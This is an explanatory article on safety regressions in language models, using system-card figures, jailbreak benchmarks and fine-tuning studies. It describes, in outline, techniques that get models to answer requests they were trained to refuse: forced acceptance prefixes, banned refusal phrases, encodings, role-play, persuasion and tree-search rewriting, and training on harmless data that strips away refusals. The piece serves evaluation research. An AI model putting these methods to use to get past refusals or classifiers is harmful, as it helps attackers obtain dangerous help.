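# Why a new AI model with more features can resist adversarial prompts less well than its predecessor

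## How models are trained to refuse, and how refusals are tested

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025, let developers switch step-by-step reasoning on or off and followed instructions better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), the newer model also broke the company's content policies more often in an automated test, by 8.7 percentage points for text prompts.

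A safety regression occurs when a new model does worse than its predecessor on the same safety test. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to answer most requests and refuse some, such as requests for help with a weapon. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input written to get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, others disguise its wording, and others build up to it over several turns of conversation.

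### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the collection also included code, images, audio and video. At this stage, a model will continue almost any text and has no consistent tendency to refuse. If a dangerous question is usually followed by an answer in documents like the prompt, the model will tend to answer it too.

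Refusals come from post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a separate reward model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from a model that grades answers against written rules.

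Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model what to refuse and how. OpenAI has described its own version step by step. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, begin by attaching the relevant safety policy to a prompt and telling a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They record the reasoning and the answer, and a judge model throws out the unsafe ones. Then they take the policy away and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the bare prompt, so that it learns to apply rules it can no longer see. In the reinforcement learning that follows, two reward models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product:

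reward = h × s

For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous question might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which earns no reward. A curt refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1, and a refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative might earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as useful as it can without breaking the policy.

OpenAI's older method, refusal training, taught models a simpler choice between complying fully and refusing outright, based on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show that this can be brittle. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two wordings. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one. This is one hand-picked example, but they also ran a controlled comparison of two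 otherwise matched models. The one with the newer training was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect, depend largely on a single pattern of that activity, called the refusal direction (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). But Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, 2026).

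### Two errors, and how testers count them

A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called needless refusal or over-refusal. How often it makes each error depends on its refusal threshold, which is how harmful a request must look before the model refuses it, and on its discrimination, which is how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever the threshold.

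Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. If its developer raises the threshold for refusal, it might refuse 80 and 4. Users would meet fewer needless refusals, but the number of harmful answers would double from 10 to 20. If the model had instead become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it might refuse 92 and 4, reducing both kinds of error. Joad and colleagues observed the trade-off directly when they strengthened refusal-related activity inside three open models. Whichever direction of activity they chose, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, as if all the directions adjusted a single control.

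Two rates recur in published tests:

violation rate = answers that break the content policy ÷ all answers graded

attack success rate = harmful answers to adversarial prompts ÷ adversarial prompts tried

If 10 of a model's 200 answers to plainly worded harmful requests break the policy, its violation rate on that set is 5%. If testers then rewrite the same requests as jailbreaks and 40 of them get a harmful answer, the attack success rate is 20%.

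Some developers publish the share of answers that do not break policy instead of the violation rate. On sexual content, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the previous model a score of 0.926 and the new one 0.866, so the violation rate rose from 7.4% to 13.4%. OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well, so neither rate describes ordinary use. Google's card has a different limitation because it gives changes in the rates but not the rates themselves. A rise of 8.7 percentage points from a base of 2% would multiply violations by more than five, while the same rise from 40% would increase them by about a fifth.

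The violation rate on plain requests is a poor predictor of the rate under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) 264 harmful requests, first as written and then in jailbroken form. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests (the violation rate) to 18.65% on the jailbroken ones (the attack success rate). They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. For violent crime, the topic on which the models were safest under plain requests, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. For sexual content, it fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbroken requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues cannot tell whether those models detected the attacks, failed to interpret the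 altered prompts, or gave answers that the automated judge misclassified.

That judge made many errors when tested on 859 answers that people had labelled. It passed 16.4% of the violating answers and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. Its error rate on acceptable answers must be lower across the whole benchmark, where it flagged only 18.65% of all answers. If it had flagged 37.9% of the acceptable answers there, and even more of the violating ones, the total would have been at least 37.9%. The labelled answers were evidently harder to judge than the rest, so their error rates cannot be used to correct the headline figures.

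Researchers also define success differently. Maple and colleagues note that some count an attack as successful when the model does not openly refuse, and others only when the answer delivers the harm the attacker sought. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, add that an attack can have a high success rate and then fail to reproduce on the next run. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparing a model with its predecessor requires using the same prompts, judge and settings for both.

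### Three meanings of "less safe"

A new model can be less safe because it complies more often with plain harmful requests or because jailbreaks work on it more often. It is also possible that the model hasn't changed and the safeguards around it have become weaker.

A model's compliance with plain harmful requests and its resistance to jailbreaks can change independently. Suppose an old and a new model both break policy on 5% of plain harmful requests, but a set of jailbreaks succeeds against the old one 20% of the time and against the new one 35% of the time. A test of plain requests would show no regression. OpenAI tests both. Its *GPT-5.1 System Card* describes a jailbreak test that inserts known jailbreaks into examples from the disallowed content test and grades the answers with the same policy graders. GPT-5.1 Thinking matched its predecessor on the jailbreaks and did worse on self-harm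 prompts that came with images. Google describes the test in the Gemini 2.5 Flash card as an automated check against its content policies, so the 8.7-point rise is evidence about policy violations in general and does not by itself show that jailbreaks had become easier.

Users rarely interact with a model that has no separate safeguards around it. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five groups by the stage at which they act. Only one group, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. The others screen the user's input, add safety instructions to the system prompt (standing text that the developer places before the conversation), intervene while the model is writing, or check the finished answer. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes two layers of safeguards in the company's programming interface,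 a fixed reminder of the safety policy and input filters. When GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on sexual content, OpenAI said it intends ChatGPT's system-level safeguards to catch what the model lets through.

A test through a public interface may measure the model and its classifiers together, and the measured success rate of jailbreaks can fall even when the model itself becomes easier to break. Suppose jailbreaks succeed against a bare model 40% of the time and a classifier blocks 90% of the harmful answers, so an outside tester sees a success rate of 4%. If jailbreaks succeed against the model's successor 60% of the time but its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful answers, the tester sees 3%. The product has improved, but the successor's weakness matters to anyone who uses the model without the classifier or gets past the classifier. Partly for this reason, the research organisation FAR.AI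 asks developers in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* to publish test results from before and after they apply safety measures. FAR.AI also points out that a model can look safe only because it is not yet capable enough to do harm.

### Two ways that safety training fails

Most explanations of jailbreaks start from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper proposed two failure modes, used them to design attacks, and tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 32 harmful requests drawn mostly from the developers' safety tests. These models are long out of date, but the two failure modes are still in use as explanations.

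Competing objectives is a failure in which a model's training to be helpful overrides its training to refuse. Models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. One attack tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic acceptance. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and post-training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Pretraining makes a refusal very unlikely after such an opening, so the model goes on to give the harmful answer. This attack worked on GPT-4 for 7 of the 32 requests. When Wei and colleagues replaced the acceptance with a neutral greeting, it worked for 2. Another attack, which banned the phrases models usually use to refuse, succeeded 8 times. It never succeeded when they reversed the rules.

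They argue that more data or a bigger model would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the training objective. The reinforcement learning behind early OpenAI assistants included a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model and a term for predicting pretraining text well, so the model was pushed to keep its pretrained behavior even while it was learning safety.

Mismatched generalisation is a failure in which a model's skills extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a common text encoding that GPT-4 had probably learned in pretraining but probably never seen in safety training. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave harmful answers to 3%. It gave unclear replies to 91%, mostly because it could not read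 the encoding, so it gave fewer harmful answers because it lacked the skill, not because it was more cautious.

The same experiments also include a case where an upgrade helped. A popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 75% with GPT-4. Claude v1.3, which its developer had apparently trained against harmful role-play, resisted every attack of that type, but each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one other method. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. For example, a filter can't flag a request written in an encoding it can't read.

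They could not inspect the internals of these commercial models, so their evidence for the two failure modes is indirect: the attacks worked, and the altered control versions mostly did not. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a later finding by Zhao and colleagues, from work on open models. They found that models have separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, and that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful. This fits competing objectives well, since in a pure case of mismatched generalisation one would expect the harm signal to be missing too.

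Researchers still build on both ideas. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis to refine, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time. The balance between attacks may have shifted since 2023. In tests by Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and encoding tricks at most 14.9%, not far above the 11.08% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that some of the models could not decode the prompts, so the low figure does not prove that refusals now extend to encoded text. They also suggest that once a model can decode the prompts, the attack works unless safety training has covered that form of input. An encoding attack may therefore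 fail against one model and succeed against its more capable successor, even if the developer has not changed the safety training.

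## New releases that resisted attacks less well than their predecessors

In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant, for quick conversation, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the share of safe answers on the company's jailbreak test fell from 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 87.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant, but rose from 95.9% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 97.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

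### GPT-5.2 Instant

OpenAI adapted its test of known jailbreaks from StrongReject, an academic benchmark. By late 2025, OpenAI's models were passing nearly all of it, so the company removed the prompts that every model, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Because the harder prompts remain, 12.2% overstates how often known jailbreaks work on GPT-5.2 Instant in general.

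OpenAI examined the failures and attributed some to errors by the automated grader and the rest to what looked like a real regression on some requests in its "illicit" category, which it said it would investigate. It did not say how many failures had each cause. Even if half were grader errors, the attack success rate would still be about 6%, more than double the old figure.

The comparison may also mix scores from two different sets of prompts, a problem OpenAI does not discuss. Removing prompts that every model passes should lower every model's score. Yet GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976 both in this comparison and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which came out a month earlier and mentions no filtering. The October version of GPT-5 Instant also scored 0.850 in both. Either OpenAI had already filtered the prompts in November, or it reused the older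 scores. If it reused them, it tested GPT-5.2 Instant on harder prompts than it used for the two earlier models, and part of the fall comes from the prompts. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score changed slightly, from 0.967 to 0.959, which suggests that OpenAI reran the test for at least that model.

Whether a new model counts as less resistant also depends on which predecessor it is compared with. On the same benchmark, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant had scored 0.683, so nearly a third of the attacks worked on it. The October version reached 0.850 and GPT-5.1 Instant 0.976. GPT-5.2 Instant therefore lost much of the latest gain but remained more resistant than the October version. OpenAI had described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the earlier chat model and better at following instructions, yet it also resisted jailbreaks far better, so new features do not always reduce robustness.

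OpenAI also ran its disallowed content test on both versions. The Thinking version improved in ten of eleven categories and kept a perfect score in the other. The Instant version's score rose from 0.883 to 0.995 on mental health and slightly on sexual content, self-harm, violence and extremism. It fell from 0.836 to 0.770 on harassment, from 0.853 to 0.827 on illicit requests and from 0.897 to 0.802 on hate. OpenAI described both versions as generally on par with their predecessors or better, although the Instant version's violation rate on hate nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%.

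OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for mature content, specifically sexualised text. Its testing suggested that this did not affect other disallowed sexual content or content involving minors. It added safeguards around the model in ChatGPT and reported that they helped. OpenAI found the jailbreak failures in a different category, illicit requests. The two changes could share a cause, but the card doesn't establish one. Any explanation also has to account for the Thinking version, released at the same time, which became safer on nearly every measure.

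### The series from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI never published a direct follow-up. Its card for the next Instant model, GPT-5.3 Instant, contains no jailbreak test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company restored the lost resistance. The nearest evidence is from the content test, where OpenAI reported that the score for nonviolent illicit requests rose from 0.832 to 0.921.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company replaced StrongReject with a harder test before launching GPT-5.4. In the new test, an attacker holds a conversation with the model, adapts to its replies and escalates. OpenAI reports the worst-case defender success rate, under which the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts.

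This score is very sensitive to small differences. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

defender success rate = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 attempts per scenario, a model that fails on 1% of attempts passes 61% of scenarios. Doubling the failure rate to 2% lowers that to 36%. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each reply, but the effect is similar. Grader errors accumulate in the same way, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would also score only 61% if the grader wrongly flagged 1% of its replies.

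OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on this test than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test and expects more variance at large attacker budgets. The card gives the scores only in a chart. This is the second time in the series that a new Instant model did worse than its predecessor under attack, and the evidence is weaker than for the first.

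OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, resists multi-turn attacks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August card for updated ChatGPT models, reports that they are comparable to recent predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports large gains on both fixed prompts and multi-turn attacks. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further GPT-6 updates from October.

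| Release | Jailbreak test | Change from the predecessor | Clearest fall on the content test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant (Nov 2025) | StrongReject | Better: 0.850 to 0.976 | Mental health: 0.944 to 0.883 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking (Nov 2025) | StrongReject | On par: 0.974 to 0.967 | Harassment: 0.815 to 0.747 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant (Dec 2025) | StrongReject, filtered | Worse: 0.976 to 0.878 | Hate: 0.897 to 0.802 |
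| GPT-5.2 Thinking (Dec 2025) | StrongReject, filtered | Better: 0.959 to 0.975 | None |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (Mar 2026) | No result | Unknown | Sexual content: 0.926 to 0.866 |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | Multi-turn | Chart, no verdict in words | Hate: 0.943 to 0.868, a grading error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | Multi-turn | Worse, "directional" | Gore: 0.867 to 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) | Multi-turn | Similar | Gore: 0.800 to 0.708 |
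| GPT-5.6 Sol, updated (Aug 2026) | Multi-turn | Comparable | Sexual content: 0.970 to 0.914 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | Fixed and multi-turn | Better on both | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Sep 2026) | Fixed and multi-turn | Better on both | None significant |

Each score in the table is the share of answers that were safe, so higher is better. In the content test, the predecessor of the August update of GPT-5.6 Sol is the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which the update replaced in ChatGPT.

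The GPT-6 gain on fixed prompts may overstate the improvement in robustness. On prompts about severe violence, the share of attacks that the model refused rose from 48.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 98.3% for Astra, but OpenAI had told its attacker models to write prompts that jailbreak earlier GPT models. Suppose two models each fall to 10% of all possible attacks, but to different ones. If testers collect only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model will fail on every prompt in the collection and the new one on about a tenth, even though the two are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models are expected to score low for this reason. The multi-turn result is better evidence for Astra, since those attackers adapt to whichever model they face and OpenAI did not train Astra against them.

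GPT-5.6 Sol looked level with GPT-5.5 under multi-turn attack, but on the same fixed prompts it did worse on one topic and better on another. On the biology prompts that OpenAI labels "high risk", a level below "severe", Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks (95% interval 3.6 to 8.1), while GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% (8.3 to 14.9). On severe violence, Sol refused 48.3% and GPT-5.5 refused 38.0%. OpenAI does not say which earlier models its attackers targeted. If they mostly targeted Sol, that alone would lower its score.

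GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology attacks. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests overall, including legitimate ones. Those scores would then reflect a lower threshold for refusing, without any improvement in telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

### Results that changed when OpenAI measured again

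Each new card rescores several older models, so the same comparison sometimes appears twice. The cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, two months apart, both compare GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant:

| Category | Card of March 2026 | Card of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit requests | 0.832 to 0.921 (better) | 0.947 to 0.927 (worse) |
| Graphic violence, later "gore" | 0.852 to 0.781 (worse) | 0.766 to 0.867 (better) |
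| Self-harm | 0.923 to 0.895 (worse) | 0.936 to 0.884 (worse) |
| Sexual content | 0.926 to 0.866 (worse) | 0.940 to 0.857 (worse) |

Two of the four changes reversed direction. The apparent improvement on nonviolent illicit requests became a slight decline. The fall on graphic violence also reversed, which supports OpenAI's warning in March that this fall had low statistical significance. The falls on self-harm and sexual content remained.

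OpenAI says scores change because it tests the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the one it launched, and because it revises its policies, graders and test conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) advises readers not to compare scores across cards. The table above also gives reason to doubt small differences within a single card.

Some of the categories are very small. Every extremism score in the May to August 2026 cards for the Instant and GPT-5.6 models is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests a test of 53 conversations. If so, one changed verdict moves the score by 1.9 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 Instant's fall from 1.000 to 0.943 amounts to three conversations.

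For the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which uses only the conversations on which two models got different verdicts and calculates how likely chance would be to split them so unevenly. With three such conversations, all going against the new model, the probability is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the fall is weak evidence of a real change. OpenAI found significant falls only on gore and sexual content.

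Both of those falls reappear in a second measurement, in the August card. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 0.604 on gore, compared with 0.812 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and 0.836 on sexual content, compared with 0.888. The fall on hate in May, from 0.904 to 0.827, was not significant, and in August both models have a perfect score. The card also includes two updates of GPT-5.5 Instant. By the second, in June, its score had risen to 0.827 on gore and 0.970 on sexual content, so a regression at launch may last only weeks.

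A grading error alone can make a new model look weaker than its predecessor. When GPT-5.5's score on hate appeared to fall from 0.943 to 0.868, OpenAI found that the grader had penalized translations of text containing disallowed content, even though OpenAI's policies allow such translations. Three months later, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 in that category.

Tests built from difficult conversations can also miss changes in ordinary use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. This simulation predicted a 40% rise in sexual content violations, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. On the content test, Sol's score in the same category barely changed (0.944 to 0.948). The predicted rise is small in absolute terms, and OpenAI used a lenient significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories.

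### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

OpenAI's cards report the company's tests of its own models. The most detailed outside comparison, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), covers three Anthropic models. Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in a first round and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, in a second. Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and used two kinds of attack on all three models, for 15,652 attempts per model.

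In both attacks, an open model with its refusals removed rewrites the request. In the persuasion attack, it does so only once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority. In the tree-search attack, it writes several versions, drops the weak ones based on the target's responses, and builds on the rest for up to three rounds. An automated scorer flags possible successes. Five AI judges from different companies then review the flagged answers, and an answer counts as harmful only if at least four judges agree that it is.

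| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5 overall, and persuasion succeeded 18 times as often. Chance cannot explain the gap, because with this many attempts the 95% margin of error on each overall rate is below half a percentage point, assuming the attempts are independent. Fable 5.1 also did worse under both strict and loose judging rules. Its rate was 2.2 times that of Fable 5 when Franco counted every answer that at least one of the five judges called harmful, and 5 times when all five had to agree.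 The ranking of Opus 4.8 is less certain, because it did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the two loosest rules.

The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests. Cybersecurity attacks on it succeeded 9.24% of the time, against 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often on subjects where a professional pretext sounds plausible. The success rate was 45.6% on psychological manipulation, and 15.7% for persuasion attacks on criminal and economic subjects, against 0.5% for Fable 5. Although Fable 5.1 was less resistant than Fable 5 overall, it did better on child safety, where the tree search succeeded 5.49% of the time, against 10.17% for Fable 5.

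How often each model replied at all changes the reading. Fable 5 returned nothing to almost half of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. The rates are linked by a simple product:

attack success rate = share of attempts that drew a reply × share of those replies that were harmful

For both attacks together, 4.8% of Fable 5's replies were harmful (2.72 ÷ 0.561), compared with 10.7% of Fable 5.1's, which shrinks the gap from a factor of 3 to 2.2. Under tree search the gap nearly closes, with 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage there came from not replying. Under persuasion it remains large, with 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the persuasion result is a real regression in robustness and that the tree-search result mostly reflects how often the models declined to engage.

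Two things complicate that conclusion. First, the models replied to different sets of prompts. If Fable 5 returned empty replies to the most obviously dangerous requests, its remaining replies are not comparable with those of a model that answered more of those requests. Second, a written refusal counts as a reply, while an empty reply may come from a safeguard classifier that blocks the exchange instead of from the model. In that case, the rise from 56.1% to 76.4% could reflect a looser classifier around Fable 5.1. An attacker who receives an empty reply has still failed to get harmful help, so the uncorrected rates are the better measure of what an attacker gets from the product.

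The most serious doubt is that the attacker changed. The second round came some months after the first, and Franco used a newer attacker model because the original was no longer the strongest available. The scorer that guides the tree search also changed. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than Fable 5 even if the two models were identical.

Franco gives three reasons to think this does not explain the gap. The attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A stronger attacker should not have made Fable 5.1 look safer on child safety. It should also have raised success about equally for both attacks, whereas the tree-search gap, counting replies only, is "exactly zero". This last figure is wrong, since the success rates in Franco's own results are 9.74% and 12.07%. The assumption that both attacks would benefit about equally is also questionable, because persuasion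 depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, while a tree search gives a weaker writer several chances to recover. A better writer could therefore gain much more under persuasion, which is the pattern Franco found.

Two attackers of similar size seem unlikely to differ by a factor of 18, so Fable 5.1 was probably easier to persuade than Fable 5. But Franco acknowledges that the size of the regression is uncertain. Rerunning Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

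### Human ratings across two generations

OpenAI and Franco both rely on AI judges, but a comparison of older models used human judges. It covered the changes from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and across one generation each of Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 adversarial prompts, half with text only and half combining text with an image. Both generations received the same prompts, and annotators who did not know which model had written an answer gave 82,256 harm ratings on a five-point scale.

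The attack success rate rose from 19% to 27% between the two GPT models and from 9% to 19% between the two Claude models. It fell from 62% to 55% for Pixtral and from 39% to 34% for Qwen. The GPT increase came entirely from prompts with images, where the rate rose from 9% to 27%, while the rate for text-only prompts fell from 30% to 26%.

These figures come from the researchers' appendix, but the main text contradicts them. It lists rates of only 4.3% on text and 6.7% with images for GPT-4o, against 26.2% and 27.4% for GPT-5. On those numbers, the overall rise would be about 21 points instead of 8, and GPT-5 would be much worse on text instead of slightly better. The appendix is more credible because its rates match the changes given in the researchers' summary for all four families. Both versions show GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing worse overall, but only the appendix shows GPT-5 improving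 on text.

Seventeen people judged the first generation and twelve the second, so a change in the raters' strictness could also look like a change in the models. That can't explain everything, since two families got worse while two got better. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than their predecessors. An outright refusal counts as harmless, so some of the rise may reflect a greater willingness to answer, as with Fable 5.1.

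### What a sound comparison needs

Both models should take the test in the same round, with the same prompts, settings and grader. OpenAI's system cards come close to this because each one rescores the older models, yet two of the four changes between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant reversed within two months. If a model writes the attack prompts, that model and anything that guides it must also stay the same.

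Comparing two models with the same grader can still mislead if the grader makes more mistakes about one than the other. Suppose both models give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the grader catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the old model's harmless answers and 8% of the new one's, perhaps because the new model discusses sensitive topics at greater length, the measured rates of harmful answers are 7.9% and 12.6%. The new model appears to have regressed even though the two are equally safe. Reviewers therefore need to check a sample of the grader's verdicts for each model and read the whole answers. Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks in a sample from Fable 5.1 opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so a reviewer who read only the opening would have marked them safe.

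Judges can also disagree widely about what counts as harmful. In Franco's panel of five, the strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers as jailbreaks and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Franco published the result under several rules, which lets readers see which comparisons depend on the choice of rule. The panel could not recover harmful answers that the first scorer had missed, so the rates are lower bounds.

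Uncertainty intervals are necessary because many of these tests are small. OpenAI gave neither an interval nor the number of prompts for GPT-5.2 Instant's fall from 0.976 to 0.878. It published intervals for the fixed attacks in the GPT-6 card, and significance tests from GPT-5.5 Instant onwards. A developer that checks eight categories at the usual 5% level should expect at least one false alarm in about a third of releases, even if nothing has changed (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%, if the categories are independent).

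Comparing a new model with its predecessor requires both fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed set is repeatable, so it can reveal whether an old weakness has returned. But developers can train against known attacks, and a set built from attacks that beat the old model will make the new one look more resistant than it is. For example, GPT-5.2 Instant's score rose from 0.575 to 0.997 on one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a tool's output are meant to take control of the model. The test came from the same data as the training, so OpenAI warned that it does not measure resistance to new attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for each model's own weak points, but the results depend on the attacker's skill and budget.

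Static disguises, such as encodings and fixed templates, succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A test using only these disguises would have made both models look almost perfectly safe, but the tree search succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5.

None of these comparisons identifies a cause. Between two releases, a developer may change the training data, training methods, content policy and classifiers, and outsiders see only the combined effect. Separating the causes requires experiments that change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed.

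## How training for new skills weakens refusals

Fine-tuning experiments come closest to changing one thing at a time. Researchers take a finished model, train it further on harmless examples, and test its refusals before and after. Refusals often weaken, even when nothing in the new data concerns safety.

Dilution occurs when later or larger training on other things weakens a model's learned refusals. The term covers three processes. New training can undo part of what safety training taught, which is called forgetting. Safety training can be shallow, so that refusals depend on the first few words of an answer and a small change to those words removes them. Safety examples can also become a smaller share of the training mix as it grows.

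### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 plainly worded harmful requests. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers that an AI judge gave the worst possible rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly did slightly less damage. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected subjects. These figures are violation rates, because the requests are not disguised, though later studies usually call this kind of result an attack success rate.

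Newer open models show the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for five passes over just 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Llama's violation rate on the same benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's from 7.3% to 63.6%. They also tested copies of both models that had first received extra refusal training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. All four copies scored 0% after the refusal training, but their rates ranged from 59.6% to 85.7% after training on the 100 harmless examples. Three of the four ended up worse than the same model without the extra refusal training. A perfect score on a refusal test is therefore a poor guide to whether the refusals will survive further training.

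But this training also damaged Llama's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. No developer would release that model. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a gentler method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set. After 100 examples, Llama's violation rate was 2.4%, lower than before the training. After 5,000, it was 44.8%, while the MMLU score was still 65.3%. This is their most important result, because the model lost many of its refusals while keeping nearly all of its knowledge. Qwen's violation rate hardly changed with the same method, rising from 7.3% to 9.1%.

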